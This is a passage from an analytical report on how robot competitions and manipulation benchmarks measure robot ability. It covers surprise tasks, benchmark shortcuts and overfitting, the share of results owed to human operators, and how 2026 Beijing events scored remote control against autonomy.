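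*NimbRo Rescue* (2018) explains how the team from Bonn completed both tasks. The team had no copy of the switch to practise on. An operator moved the robot's half-closed hand around the lever and then lowered the whole robot to push the lever down, which worked on the first attempt. For the plug, the team lengthened the fingers of the robot's left hand before the run. A second operator guided that hand, and a camera in the other hand showed whether the plug was in. Inserting the plug took several attempts.

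In both cases people recognised the object and worked out what to do with it. The result is good evidence that NimbRo's robot and controls were flexible enough for an improvised job, but weak evidence about the robot's own ability to handle surprises, since the operators handled this one. A robot doing the plug task by itself would have to track a flexible cable, find the second socket, plan a movement and line up the tip. *Model-Based Manipulation of Linear Flexible Objects with Visual Curvature Feedback* (2020) describes these steps for a laboratory version of the task.

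The plug was also easier than it looked. Popular Science's *The DARPA Robotics Challenge Was A Bust* complains that it was a prop with no prongs, held in place by magnets. A real plug has to be almost perfectly aligned to go in, but a magnet pulls in a slightly crooked one. The article adds that the surprise replaced a harder task in DARPA's original plan, reconnecting a hose. An organiser who invents a task late has little chance to find out how hard it is, and good reason to keep it simple so that most teams don't fail.

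Having two different surprise tasks also makes the DRC scores slightly harder to compare. Scientific American reported that CHIMP earned its eight points on the first day, when the task was the switch, while KAIST and IHMC earned theirs on the second day, when it was the plug. If NimbRo's experience was typical, the plug was harder.

A manufacturing contest at the World Robot Summit in 2018 made better use of surprise. Robots had to assemble a belt drive, and in the last round the organisers changed some of the parts. At the highest level of difficulty, a chain and toothed wheels replaced the rubber belt and pulleys, so the robots needed completely different ways of handling them. Teams received the specifications the day before and the parts two hours before, according to *Robots Assembling Machines* (2019). They also had to build the original version in the same trial, so full marks required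 a system that could switch between products. A machine hurriedly rebuilt around the chain could not have fitted the belt. Teams still had a day to write new programs, so the contest tested how quickly people could adapt the system as well as how flexible it was.

### Amazon's unseen items

Amazon's first contest, in 2015, varied only the arrangement of the products. Correll and colleagues report that each team drew one of five shelf layouts at random ten minutes before its run. The organisers had designed the layouts to be equally difficult. They also gave the robot a file listing the contents of each bin, so it did not have to search the shelf for a product, only pick it out from the other items in its bin.

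Some regularities remained even though the layout was drawn at random. A bottle of glue stood upright and clear of the walls, alone in its bin in four of the five layouts. Robots picked it seven times, more than any other product and almost a fifth of all correct picks that year. The 2016 contest was less regular, with 39 products in any orientation and sometimes partly hidden behind others, according to *Team Delft's Robot Winner of the Amazon Picking Challenge 2016*.

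The 2017 edition introduced products that teams had never seen. These made up half of the items in each run, and the rest came from a known set of 40. Morrison and colleagues, who built the winning robot, Cartman, say that teams received the items 45 minutes before the run. *Design of a Multi-Modal End-Effector and Grasping System* (2017) gives the same figure and notes that new items earned bonus points. *Robotic Pick-and-Place of Novel Objects in Clutter with Multi-Affordance Grasping* (2017), by the joint team from MIT and Princeton, gives 30 minutes.

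Cartman's team spent those minutes teaching the robot about the new items:

1. Team members put two new items at a time into a container under the robot's camera and photographed each in seven positions.
2. Software separated the items from the background and labelled them, and a person checked the labels and corrected them where necessary.
3. The team added the pictures to its collection of known items. All of this took about seven minutes.
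4. The image-recognition network then trained on the enlarged collection for 30 to 35 minutes, until shortly before the run.

The "unseen" items were therefore in the robot's training data by the time the run began. *Fast Object Learning and Dual-arm Coordination for Cluttered Stowing, Picking, and Packing* (2018) describes a similar approach by NimbRo, which came second. These results show that a robot can learn a batch of new products in less than an hour with some human help. That is useful in a warehouse, where somebody could photograph new stock as it arrives, but handling an object that turns up without notice is a different ability.

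The MIT-Princeton team came closer to the second ability. Its system matched camera images to product pictures supplied by Amazon, without retraining. It also weighed each item and checked the weight against Amazon's list. In the stowing final, it put away all 20 items in 32 attempts and identified every one correctly. The team won that task and was the only one to stow all the known and new items. The system still needed a picture and a weight for each product, but a warehouse would normally have both.

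In a room-tidying contest at the World Robot Challenge 2020, the organisers included some objects that were not in the rule book. The robot in *World Robot Challenge 2020 -- Partner Robot* (2022) sorted objects into the right category 92 per cent of the time overall, but only two of the four unlisted ones. Four objects are far too few to measure the difference, but the result shows that the overall figure cannot be assumed to hold for new objects.

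### Firefighting at a real fire station

The World Humanoid Robot Games combined several of these methods in August 2026. The Games had used model rooms for their practical events a year earlier, but this time the organisers held the firefighting contest at a working fire station (Sun, 2026, *23 humanoid robot teams compete in firefighting missions at 2nd WHRG*, Global Times).

Each robot had 30 minutes for three jobs. It first had to find two simulated hazardous substances, which the organisers had placed at random, and send back images so the judges could confirm what the substances were. It then had to find and close three open valves of different types, also chosen at random. Finally, it had to locate a fire, find an extinguisher and spray until the fire was out. Firefighters lit the fire and watched to see whether the robot used the extinguisher properly.

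Three of the 12 teams that ran on the main day finished. It was raining, and the changing light made it harder for the robots to recognise things. Yang Liqi, whose UniX AI team finished, said the rain and light were one reason several others had failed that morning, and that real conditions often differ from those the team simulates in its laboratory. The robot from Tiangong, better known for the 100-metre record, completed only one of the three jobs.

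The valves make this a harder test than the DRC, where teams knew the only type of valve months ahead. To close three types without knowing in advance which ones, a robot has to recognise each valve or have an operator who does. Even so, parts of the event were predictable enough to program. UniX AI wrote a routine for the extinguisher that allowed up to three attempts and stopped when the robot saw white smoke. On the day, the robot's hand needed two tries to line up with its target.

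The completion rate of one in four is evidence of how far the robots are from being useful to a fire brigade. It doesn't show how much of the difficulty came from the real site, because nobody ran the same robots through the same jobs indoors. The robots may have failed because of the rain, the random valves or the difficulty of the jobs themselves. It is also unclear how much credit the robots deserve for the three successes, because Sun saw team members in virtual-reality headsets adjusting their robots remotely just before their runs, and does not say how much control people had during the runs.

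### Four checks on robot-learning benchmarks

In simulation, researchers can separate such causes by changing one detail, keeping everything else the same, and running a policy thousands of times. In *What Are We Actually Benchmarking in Robot Manipulation?* (2026), Jiang, Tan and colleagues did this with five popular benchmarks: LIBERO, CALVIN, SimplerEnv, RoboCasa and RoboTwin 2.0. In each benchmark, a policy controls one or two simulated robot arms and has to move objects. LIBERO is the most widely used, with 79 papers reporting results on it in March 2026 alone.

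They devised four diagnostics, each for a different way in which a high score can fail to reflect general skill.

**Shortcuts.** LIBERO gives policies written instructions from a fixed, public list. People take a high score to mean that a policy understands the instructions and has learned broadly useful skills. Because the list is fixed, Jiang and colleagues trained a small model that could not read the instructions. It received, in effect, a task number and learned which movements went with each one. The model had about 90 million parameters (the adjustable values in a network) and had not been trained beforehand on large collections of robot data.

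This model succeeded in 99.0, 100.0, 98.8 and 92.4 per cent of trials on LIBERO's four sets of tasks. The best published results were 99.8, 100.0, 99.5 and 98.8 per cent. OpenVLA, a well-known policy with seven billion parameters, did worse on all four. The comparison somewhat overstates the small model's performance, because Jiang and colleagues saved several versions during training and reported the one that did best on the test itself. Using the last version instead lowered the average from 97.6 to 95.1 per cent, which is still very high for a model that can't read its instructions.

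The shortcut did not work as well on RoboCasa and RoboTwin 2.0, which vary their objects and scenes much more than LIBERO does. The same kind of model scored 18.8 per cent on RoboCasa, where the best published result was 79.2, and about 60 per cent on RoboTwin 2.0, where the best was about 96. Jiang and colleagues say their result doesn't count against the policies at the top of LIBERO's ranking. Those policies may well be capable, but their LIBERO scores can't show that they are.

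**Statistical significance.** Most papers publish only an average success rate, which is often not enough to tell whether a new policy is better than the last one. Suppose two policies face the same 500 trials, and the first succeeds in 470 and the second in 475. If the second succeeded in every trial the first did, plus five more, the difference would pass the usual 5 per cent significance test. If the two failed in completely different trials, the second would have succeeded in 30 trials where the first failed, and the first in 25 where the second failed, so the difference could easily be chance. The published averages would be 94 and 95 per cent in both cases.

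Jiang and colleagues calculated how large the gap between two average scores must be to be statistically significant regardless of the pattern of individual results. Only 19.8 per cent of the claimed improvements on the previous best were that large on LIBERO, and 19.7 per cent on SimplerEnv. The shares were 53.3 per cent on RoboCasa and 73.7 per cent on RoboTwin 2.0, partly because these benchmarks have fewer published results, with wider gaps between them. Many of the other improvements may be real, but nobody can confirm them from the averages.

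Creeping overfitting happens when a field uses the same test for years and its policies become tuned to that test. Jiang and colleagues distinguish between fitting the exact trials in the test and fitting the narrow range of conditions those trials come from.

CALVIN is an example of the second form. Policies train on three simulated tables and are tested on a fourth, where they attempt chains of five tasks. The score is the average number completed. During training, the blocks can start anywhere within a certain range, but in the official test they always start in the same positions. Jiang and colleagues drew new test positions from the training range and changed nothing else. A policy that had learned to handle blocks throughout that range should have scored about the same.

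| Policy | Tasks completed, official positions | Tasks completed, new positions | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-VLA | 4.17 | 3.14 | 25% |
| GR-1 | 3.24 | 2.50 | 23% |
| RoboFlamingo | 2.37 | 1.87 | 21% |

All three policies did clearly worse with the new positions. X-VLA completed the whole chain in 709 of 1,000 attempts with the official positions and 459 with the new ones. The policies had seen positions like these in training, so the drop did not require an unusual test.

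Jiang and colleagues point out that newer policies lost more, as one would expect if tuning to the test had built up over time. But the losses are much closer in proportion, at 21 to 25 per cent, so it is also possible that the official positions happen to be easier than average. Both explanations could be partly right. Either way, 4.17 overstates how well X-VLA handles blocks across the range it trained on. The order of the three policies did not change, so the official score was still a fair guide to which was best.

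Easy positions are a less likely explanation for the results of a similar experiment on SimplerEnv, where the task was to stack one coloured block on another. When the blocks started on top of other blocks instead of on the table, X-VLA's success rate fell from 59.7 to 31.3 per cent, while the rate for CogACT, a weaker policy, hardly changed. When the instruction reversed the colours, CogACT's rate fell from 20.8 to 9.7 per cent and X-VLA's fell much less. The training data contained both situations. Jiang and colleagues suspect that the stronger policies had learned to act as if blocks always sit on the table, because the benchmark's single fixed camera makes height difficult to judge.

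They found almost no sign of the first form, fitting the exact trials. Drawing new trials in the same way as the official ones changed success on LIBERO by less than one percentage point and scores on CALVIN by at most 0.11 tasks.

**Training data close to the test.** A high score on SimplerEnv isn't necessarily evidence that a policy can carry its skills from one setting to another. The benchmark tests policies in a simulator, and they are usually trained on recordings from real robots, but the rules don't restrict the training data. Jiang and colleagues recorded 120 scripted demonstrations for each of the four tasks in the same simulator, with objects within a few millimetres of their official starting positions, and trained a very small policy for each task. These policies succeeded in 91 of 96 trials, compared with 92 for X-VLA, which has about 40 times as many parameters and had trained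 on a wide range of robot data. The scores don't show which would cope in a new setting. The other four benchmarks don't have this problem because their training data was always close to the test, so nobody could mistake a high score for evidence of transfer between settings.

In their audit, Jiang and colleagues could rerun only a few policies, because most teams do not release both the trained policy and the program that produced its score. They also had no real household tasks to check the benchmarks against. Their results show that some scores overstate the policies' skill, but not how well any of these policies would do in a kitchen.

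### Why RoboChallenge saw no overfitting

*RoboChallenge* (Yakefu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark that seems to contradict this. It lets researchers test their policies over the internet on ten real robot arms, with 30 tasks on or around a table. The starting positions are fixed, and the organisers acknowledge that policies could overfit to them, but write that "in practice, we have not observed this overfitting".

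The object positions were fixed because random placement by people had proved unreliable. In an experiment, three groups of testers set up the objects for the same policies. One group had collected the training data, one had only read the instructions, and one had developed the policies. The developers got better results because they had noticed where the robot tended to succeed and kept putting objects there, though their placement looked random. Testers who had only read the instructions got erratic results because they did not know how much the positions were supposed to vary.

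RoboChallenge therefore keeps some of the recorded demonstrations out of the training data it releases. Before each run, a tester sees the first image of one of these recordings laid over the live camera picture and moves the objects until the two match. Every policy then faces nearly the same starting scenes, and no developer chooses them. Amazon dealt with the same problem in its 2017 final by having judges vigorously shuffle the 16 items that teams had placed in their own storage boxes.

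The two findings conflict less than they appear to. RoboChallenge's organisers were worried about policies fitting the exact trials, and Jiang and colleagues found almost no such fitting either. The large drop on CALVIN came from testing a narrow part of the training range. RoboChallenge takes its starting scenes from the demonstrations, so those scenes probably cover more of the range, and a policy has less to gain from specialising in one part.

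RoboChallenge was also new. Yakefu and colleagues had results from only five policies, two of which they had tuned themselves, and the best succeeded in 42.67 per cent of trials. Creeping overfitting builds up as researchers try many versions and publish the ones that score best, so it has had little time to develop in a benchmark's first weeks. Using real robots may also limit overfitting, because the light changes from day to day and the cameras drift slightly, so no run is an exact repeat.

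Yakefu and colleagues make their remark about overfitting in a single sentence and describe no experiment to support it. They did not, for example, move the objects to new positions within the training range and compare the scores, as Jiang and colleagues did on CALVIN. Their statement is evidence that nothing had obviously gone wrong by October 2025, but it is weaker evidence that the design prevents overfitting. The risk is likely to grow, because the organisers publish videos of every test and later teams can study the starting scenes.

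The SubT final was both a fair comparison and an unfamiliar test, because every team faced the same course and none had seen it in that form. This works for a one-time event. A service that tests new policies all year would have to keep replacing its starting scenes and rerun the older policies each time to keep the scores comparable.

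## How much of the performance belongs to the human operator

A hidden course is a weak test of a robot's own judgement if a person can see the new scene through the robot's cameras and decide what to do. Both the DRC and SubT had human operators, so their scores belong to teams of people and machines. Anyone using such a score as evidence about the machine has to find out what the people contributed.

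### Who does what when a robot turns a valve

Turning a valve involves finding it, deciding how to grip and turn it, and working out how the robot's joints should move. An operator can do all of this or leave parts of it to software. Boston Engineering, which DARPA chose to lead a team of independent observers at the DRC, sorted the teams' methods by how much work they left to the operator. The middle three rows of the table follow its scheme. The top row shows how an Avatar XPRIZE robot would turn the valve, and the bottom row shows the imaginary robot that can find valve 204 by itself.

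| Method | Who finds the valve | Who decides how to turn it | Who works out the movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teleoperation by copying | Person, through the robot's cameras | Person | Person moves their own arm and the robot copies it |
| Teleoperation joint by joint | Person | Person | Person sets the angle of each joint |
| Teleoperation of the hand | Person | Person | Person moves a marker to where the hand should go, and software calculates the joint angles |
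| Supervised autonomy | Person lays a virtual model of the valve over the sensor data | Programmers, months earlier; the operator gives the order | Software |
| Full autonomy | Software | Software, choosing from a library of plans | Software |

A spectator would see much the same thing in all five cases. The DRC also gave the same point for the valve task whether the operator or the robot did the work, although some other contests give remote control a lower score.

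A whole run is hard to assign to one row because operators switched between methods. They told Atkeson and colleagues that they wanted to be able to move a single joint, steer a hand, mark a target or start a complete task, and to switch quickly between these. Atkeson and colleagues conclude that no robot in the DRC was fully teleoperated or fully autonomous, even within a single task.

The teams divided the work in similar ways. People located the objects, and software planned the robot's steps and kept it balanced. People could also correct the steps, and Boston Engineering found that every team that crossed the tilted cinder blocks placed or adjusted individual footsteps. The crossing took 7 minutes and 40 seconds on average. A point for the blocks is therefore good evidence that a robot could balance on uneven ground, but weaker evidence that it could choose where to put its feet.

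### How DRC teams worked through a bad connection

DARPA had degraded the link between operator and robot to encourage autonomy, since an operator who sees only an occasional picture can't steer the robot's hand towards a valve by watching it move. But it left a slow line of about 9,600 bits per second open throughout the course.

That is far too slow for video. A 50-kilobyte photograph would take more than 40 seconds to arrive. The main cameras on NimbRo's Avatar XPRIZE robot needed 14.7 million bits per second, according to *Robust Immersive Telepresence and Mobile Telemanipulation*, which is about 1,500 times what this line could carry. But the line could carry the positions of the robot's joints. Thirty joint angles of 16 bits each come to 480 bits, so in principle the operator could receive a new set 20 times a second.

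Several teams made good use of this. Boston Engineering describes the method, which worked roughly as follows for the valve:

1. While the fast connection was working, the operator received camera images and a laser scan of the robot's surroundings.
2. The operator placed a virtual valve on top of the real one in the scan.
3. When the fast connection became poor, the robot kept sending its joint angles over the slow line. Software used them to draw the robot's current pose inside the old scan.
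4. The operator gave the order to turn the valve and watched the virtual robot do it.

IHMC turned the valve in this way with almost no new images. The method works only if the robot's estimate of its position is accurate and nothing else has moved. When the estimate was wrong, a robot sometimes made the correct movements with its hand beside the valve.

The restricted link tested something useful, because rescue teams often have poor connections. But it rewarded teams for storing a good picture of the scene, which a person still interpreted. Atkeson and colleagues write that teams relied too heavily on the operator and the permanent slow line. They suspect this happened because many teams were mostly specialists in hardware and control, who used standard software libraries for perception. If DARPA had cut the connection for long stretches, as the rock did in SubT, a robot would have had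 to check for itself whether it was holding the valve.

Boston Engineering found little sign that the limits on data had favoured the more autonomous teams. Some successful teams adapted their methods to these limits, and others ignored them. The best teams differed markedly in how much autonomy they used.

### Expert operators and their mistakes

Operators' mistakes lost teams points, as we would expect if operators did so much of the work. All of the top six teams, including the winner, KAIST, had at least one major operator error that led to a fall, a reset, a long delay or a failed task.

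Time pressure caused people to make mistakes, but the teams' reports gave no evidence that any robot lost its balance because it moved too fast. Atkeson and colleagues had first suspected speed as the reason robots fell. CHIMP's operators tried to get a good time, and their robot fell. WPI-CMU told its operators not to hurry, finished its first run about 30 seconds before the hour was up, and never fell.

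A DRC score can therefore overstate a robot's ability when a skilled operator earns points the robot could not earn alone, or understate it when a careless operator loses points the robot could have earned. Atkeson and colleagues entered the contest believing that robots were the main problem and came away believing that operators were. They attribute both the good performance and many of the failures to the operators.

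The most thorough evidence on the operators comes from Norton, Ober and colleagues (2017), in *Analysis of human–robot interaction at the DARPA Robotics Challenge Finals*. Twenty of the 23 teams let observers into their control rooms, and the observers watched all 23 robots on the course. The researchers broke each task into smaller steps, such as walking to the door or opening it, and classified the steps by the kind of movement required. For each step they recorded the number of attempts, the time taken and any serious incidents. They compared these results with how each team controlled its robot and displayed its data.

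Teams did better when they balanced the operator's abilities with the robot's, and when they combined camera images, laser scans and a model of the robot in one view that the operator could rotate. Boston Engineering, summarising the same research, reports that simulating a movement on screen before ordering the robot to carry it out was the only technique that made a statistically significant difference on its own. Well-trained teams that did this were more than two and a half times as successful at completing tasks as teams that did not.

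The observers also predicted the scores before the event, using what they had learned at the DRC's trials in 2013. Their predictions were within one point for 71 per cent of the teams, compared with 45 per cent for the teams' own predictions and an expected 31 per cent for random guesses. This is fairly good evidence that the observers had identified factors that mattered. It doesn't show how much the operators' methods mattered on their own, because the predictions also took account of other factors, such as how stable the robot was.

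Stability was very important. Seven teams had robots that could hold a pose without toppling over, usually on wheels, tracks or several legs. These robots fell in 2.4 per cent of their attempts to move from one place to another, compared with 10.3 per cent for the others. They completed the valve task in half the average time, while the less stable robots took about a fifth longer than average. Four of the top five teams had stable robots, but so did two teams that scored nothing.

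These are all correlations among a small number of teams. A team with plenty of money and time could build a stable robot, write a good simulator and train its operators well, and no one could tell from the results which of these had helped most. A better way to measure the operator's contribution is to run the same robots with and without an operator.

### The same robots with and without an operator

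In *Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy* (2022), Robinson, Williams and colleagues made this comparison using the robots of CSIRO Data61, the team that came second in SubT. Several of the researchers had helped develop the system. The paper reports on 16 search missions, but only 12 form the controlled comparison.

The other four were hour-long runs in natural caves in Queensland, which the team held when DARPA cancelled its cave event. In the recordings, the operator steered robots directly for less than nine minutes of the four hours. The team scored 16 of 44 objects, of which the robots detected 14 and the operator found two by inspecting the map. Because the operator had intervened so little, Robinson and colleagues wondered whether the robots could manage without one.

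The team set up the controlled comparison at a CSIRO test site in Brisbane, with tunnels, ramps, stairs, loose ground and dead ends. Each mission lasted 30 minutes and had 16 hidden objects of the kinds used in SubT. The team usually sent out three robots, two tracked and one four-legged, and added a fourth in one pair of missions. They rearranged the barriers and objects each day to make three different courses.

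Two operators took part, each with about 100 earlier runs behind them. On each course, each operator did two missions:

- **With intervention.** The operator could do anything that SubT allowed, such as steering a robot, giving it a destination or marking an area for it to search first.
- **Without intervention.** The operator sent the robots off and then had to leave them alone, even if one was stuck or about to enter ground where the operator expected it to struggle. Safety staff could stop a robot only to prevent harm or damage.

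In both conditions, the robots sent back pictures of possible finds, and the operator decided which to submit. The robots could not make this decision themselves because their detectors were set to accept many false alarms to avoid missing real objects. In the missions without intervention, the operator could confirm a correct find but could not fix a wrong label or position.

| Course | Operator | Objects found with intervention | Objects found without |
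|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First | 15 | 15 |
| 1 | Second | 16 | 13 |
| 2 | First | 14 | 7 |
| 2 | Second | 14 | 14 |
| 3 | First | 15 | 14 |
| 3 | Second | 16 | 16 |
| Total of 96 | | 90 | 79 |

Robinson and colleagues give the second total as 81, but the individual mission results add up to 79. The difference is probably two objects that the second operator confirmed on course 2 after time had run out.

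The robots found most of the objects without anyone directing them. In three of the six pairs they did as well as with help, and in a fourth they found only one object fewer. One pair, on course 2, accounts for seven of the 11 objects that separate the totals. There, a robot got through a narrow gap left by an added obstacle but did not continue, because the software did not give it a new task on the other side. The operator, who was not allowed to help, thought steering it a little way past a chair or setting a couple of waypoints would have been enough. On the same course that day, the second operator's robots found 14 objects without help. Two runs are too few to tell how often robots would get stuck in such a place.

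The operator therefore added little to the score when the robots were making progress, but a few seconds of help could add several objects when they were stuck. With intervention, the robots also covered about 11 per cent more ground and found their first object sooner, after an average of 2 minutes and 24 seconds instead of 3 minutes and 2 seconds. Safety staff had to stop two robots in the missions with intervention and three in the missions without it, which is too small a difference to mean much.

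Operators seldom used a joystick, even when they were free to, and steered robots directly for only about two minutes per mission. For 70 per cent of the time, the robots drove themselves, following the operator's priorities. The software treated each place to explore as a task, and the robots bid for tasks according to how well placed and equipped they were. An operator could add a task or mark a region as important, and the robots determined which one would go and how to get there. The operators said they intervened mainly to save time, to get robots through difficult ground and to send them where they expected to find more objects.

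Intervention also had drawbacks. Operators with full control took 1 minute and 43 seconds on average to look at a picture of a possible find, compared with 1 minute and 8 seconds when they could only watch. They then took another 1 minute and 41 seconds to submit it, compared with 31 seconds. In a real search, a survivor would wait longer because the operator was busy directing robots. One operator recalled an earlier cave run in which people took over because they did not trust the software, and damaged the robots by making them roll over. After watching the robots work alone, both operators said they would probably intervene less in future.

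The experiment has some weaknesses. The mission with intervention always came first, so by the second mission the operator had already seen the course and many of the objects. This may have made it easier to confirm finds quickly, and so made the robots working alone look better than they were. Both operators were experts who had worked at the site before, and results with beginners could be quite different. The team also placed radio relays around the course in advance, because the robots could not decide for themselves where to drop them. In SubT the operator had to handle this during the run.

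Even the missions without intervention were not fully autonomous, since a person still judged every find. Robots that submitted all their false alarms would quickly have used up the reports SubT permitted. The comparison is therefore good evidence that CSIRO Data61's robots could explore by themselves, but no evidence that they could have earned a similar score without a person to recognise what they had found.

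### Judges as operators in the Avatar XPRIZE

In the Avatar XPRIZE, the operator was part of the system under test. If teams had supplied their own operators, as they did in the DRC, a good result might have come from a good interface or from an expert who had learned to work with a bad one.

DRC operators had practised for months, often with software they had written themselves. Boston Engineering mentions that team THOR's display marked obstacles with blocks and vertical lines. Outside observers found it hard to relate these to real objects, but the team's operators may have been used to them. A success with such a display doesn't show that anyone else could use the robot.

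Using judges avoided this problem. The organisers' 2018 guidelines called for "an untrained operator". According to Hauser and colleagues, the organisers later allowed up to an hour of training because they thought a complete beginner was unlikely to be proficient straight away.

Although the judges were new to each robot, they were not new to robots of this kind. They had technical backgrounds and had to confirm that virtual reality did not make them sick. For the final, the organisers picked the judges who had operated the most robots in the semifinals. They also used the semifinal results to estimate each judge's skill, and assigned two operators to each team so that average skill was about the same across teams. This made it less likely that a team would win because it had better operators.

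A judge with less than an hour's training has little time to learn to work around a robot's faults, so a judge completing the course is much better evidence of a good interface than the robot's developer completing it. NimbRo and Pollen Robotics, which came first and second, had operator stations that adjusted to what the judge was doing. NimbRo's showed the view from a rear camera when the robot reversed. Pollen's enlarged the map when the robot was driving and shrank it when the robot was handling something. Operators said Pollen's robot simply did what they wanted, although it had little automation.

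After each run in the final, the judges answered 23 questions about the system they had used. Hauser and colleagues correlated each answer with the number of tasks completed, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. The correlation was 0.64 for how well judges could concentrate on the tasks instead of the controls, and 0.63 for how well they could handle objects. It was only 0.17 for whether most people would learn the system quickly, perhaps because judges rated most of the systems as easy to learn. Because the judges answered after the run, those who had completed the course may have remembered the controls more favorably.

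The design did not completely separate the effect of the interface from that of the operator, because teams also differed in how well they trained the judges who operated their robots. Hauser and colleagues think that the quality of this training helped distinguish the very best teams, and NimbRo had trained its judges on copies of the competition objects. The results therefore reflect the robot, the interface and the training together. A customer who bought the robot would probably get training too, but it would not be tailored to ten known tasks.

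Even here, some of the work was automated. Robots that walked or balanced on two wheels had software to keep them upright. Four of the finalists said they had functions to assist the operator, for example by pushing the arm away from obstacles. With NimbRo's robot, the judge decided which stones to touch and which one to take, but software classified their texture. Microphones in the robot's fingertip recorded the sound of the finger on the surface, and a neural network labeled short pieces of the recording as rough or smooth. If the surface was rough, a small motor made the judge's fingertip vibrate.

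### What remote control reveals about a robot

When a person completes a task by controlling a robot, the robot's body is capable of that task. The arms are strong enough, the hands can hold the object, and the cameras and other sensors provide enough information for a human operator. Engineers who want to automate the task then know they don't need a better body, at least under the same conditions.

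Remote control is also a good way to compare robot bodies, because people make the decisions in every case. To use the drill in the Avatar final, a robot had to hold it and press the trigger at the same time. Hauser and colleagues consider this almost impossible with a simple gripper with two parallel jaws, however clever the operator. All four robots that completed the course had hands with three or more fingers. A failure is harder to interpret, since the fault may lie with the hand, the interface, the connection or the operator.

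Success by remote control is not evidence that a robot could decide what to do. Testing that requires removing the operator, as Robinson and colleagues did. Their robots explored well but still needed a person to tell a backpack from a false alarm.

People who build rescue robots could object that the whole team's performance matters, because there will nearly always be an operator. That is reasonable if the purpose is to keep people out of danger. A robot that a firefighter steers through a burning building is useful even if it can't make any decisions. But then the test operators have to be like the people who will use the robot. Boston Engineering expects the typical user to know a lot about disasters and little about robots. The Avatar final came closer to testing with such users than the DRC did, although its judges had a much better connection than a rescuer could count on.

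The objection is less convincing when the robots are meant to save labour. One person can steer only one robot at a time, and an operator in Robinson's experiment said that whoever picks up the joystick can't do anything else. With supervised autonomy, the same person looked after three or four robots. A restaurant with remote-controlled robot cooks would still have to pay one person to steer each robot.

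## How scoring rules weigh remote control against autonomy

When a contest admits both remote-controlled and autonomous robots, the organisers must decide how much to penalise an operator's help. The DRC did not penalise it, but the Beijing half marathon of April 2026 added a fixed proportion to the robot's time, and the size of that proportion decided the winner.

About 40 per cent of the teams entered robots that navigated by themselves, and the others steered theirs by remote control. The robots started 30 seconds apart, and electronic chips recorded each robot's time. Both groups appeared in one ranking, but the Beijing government's *Who is Winner?* (2026) explains that the organisers multiplied each remote-controlled robot's time by 1.2, so 60 minutes counted as 72.

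A remote-controlled robot made by Honor started first and finished first, in 48:19, according to CGTN (2026). The organisers multiplied its time by 1.2, which brought it to 57:59. An autonomous Honor robot became champion with a time of 50:26, which the organisers left unchanged.

### The break-even multiplier

The remote-controlled robot took 2,899 seconds and the autonomous one took 3,026. The remote-controlled robot would have won the title if the multiplier on its time had been less than about 1.044 (3,026 divided by 2,899).

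Autonomous Honor robots also took the next two places, in about 51 and 53 minutes, according to the Associated Press, which cited Chinese state television. With other multipliers, the remote-controlled robot would have ranked higher or lower among these three.

| Multiplier | Adjusted time of the remote-controlled robot | Position relative to the three autonomous Honor robots |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48:19 | Ahead of all three |
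| 1.04 | 50:15 | Ahead of all three |
| 1.05 | 50:44 | Behind the winner, close to the runner-up |
| 1.1 | 53:09 | Behind the first two, close to the third |
| 1.2 (the actual rule) | 57:59 | Behind all three |
| 2 | 1:36:38 | Behind all three |

Under the actual rule, the remote-controlled robot would have had to finish in less than 42:02 to win, over eight minutes faster than the champion. Honor had built both robots, so it would have won either way. But the organisers had promised the winning team orders worth more than a million yuan, according to the Beijing government (2025), so if the remote-controlled robot had belonged to a rival, the multiplier would also have determined which company got those orders.

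The 57:59 is an adjusted time, not one that any robot ran. It is slower than Jacob Kiplimo's human record of 57:20, although the robot covered the distance nine minutes faster than he did. The organisers could have produced the same ranking by leaving remote-controlled times alone and dividing autonomous times by 1.2, which would have given the champion 42:02. Adjusted times are useful only for ranking robots under one rule and shouldn't be compared with times from other races.

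A multiplier also adds more minutes to a slow robot's time than to a fast one's. It added 9:40 to the fastest remote-controlled time, but it would add 36 minutes to a time of three hours. Under the provisional formula that 孙 reported in *2026北京亦庄人形机器人半程马拉松将实现人机共跑* (2025), the organisers would add penalties for breaking the rules after the multiplication, so a five-minute penalty would add five minutes to any penalised team's time.

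### Half points at the World Humanoid Robot Games

In August 2026, also in Beijing, the World Humanoid Robot Games penalized remote control much more heavily. 闫 reports that in the events that imitated real jobs, autonomous robots kept all their points and remote-controlled robots kept half. A remote-controlled robot that finished everything therefore scored the same as an autonomous robot that finished half.

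The hotel contest had three jobs: moving luggage, restocking guest rooms and making beds. Judges also considered collisions and how smoothly the robots worked, but suppose for simplicity that each job earned one point. A remote-controlled robot that did all three would get half credit, or 1.5 points, and lose to an autonomous robot that did two. One that did only two would tie with an autonomous robot that did one.

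Under this rule, a team that expects to complete 90 per cent of the work by remote control and 50 per cent autonomously has reason to compete autonomously, because it would score 50 instead of 45. Spectators would then see half the work left undone, although the robot could have done nearly all of it with an operator.

The two Beijing rules are hard to compare directly because one multiplies a time and the other multiplies points. Multiplying a time by 1.2 amounts to counting about 83 per cent of the robot's average speed, whereas the Games counted 50 per cent of its points. At the Games' rate, the half-marathon time of 48:19 would have become more than an hour and a half.

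The Games treated athletics differently again. Most track events required full autonomy, which in effect gave remote control no points. For the obstacle race, the organisers dropped the adjustment for control method because they wanted to test how stable and tough the robots were on difficult ground, according to 人民網日本語版's *「完全自律走行」ロボット登場 世界人型ロボ競技大会がさらに進化* (2026). That is sensible, because it hardly matters who steers if the question is whether a robot's legs can survive the course.

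The 8.64-second record in the 100-metre sprint may come from an event that still allowed remote control, but the sources are unclear. 闫 says full autonomy was compulsory except in "the 100-meter and 400-meter hurdles", which could mean two hurdles races, or the flat 100 metres and one hurdles race. 人民網日本語版 lists the 400 metres, the 1,500 metres and the relay among the races that became fully autonomous, but not the 100 metres.

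Even in the fully autonomous races, people started and stopped the robots. 新京报's *解码机器人赛跑* (2026) explains that an operator listened for the starting gun and then sent the command to run, so a false start was the operator's fault. After the finish, officials reminded operators over an intercom to stop their robots remotely. In one 400-metre heat, a robot stood at the start while its two rivals ran the whole race. 极目新闻's *机器人运动会上演花式摔倒* (2026) suggests that the robot had not heard the gun, but if its team used the usual procedure, the operator or the radio link may have been at fault.

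### Why race results cannot supply the multiplier

Honor's two robots might offer a way to calculate a fair multiplier. They were the same model, called Flash in the captions to Xinhua's *Humanoid robot surpasses human half-marathon world record in Beijing* (2026), and the autonomous one took 4.4 per cent longer. Multiplying the remote-controlled robot's time by 1.044 would have put them level.

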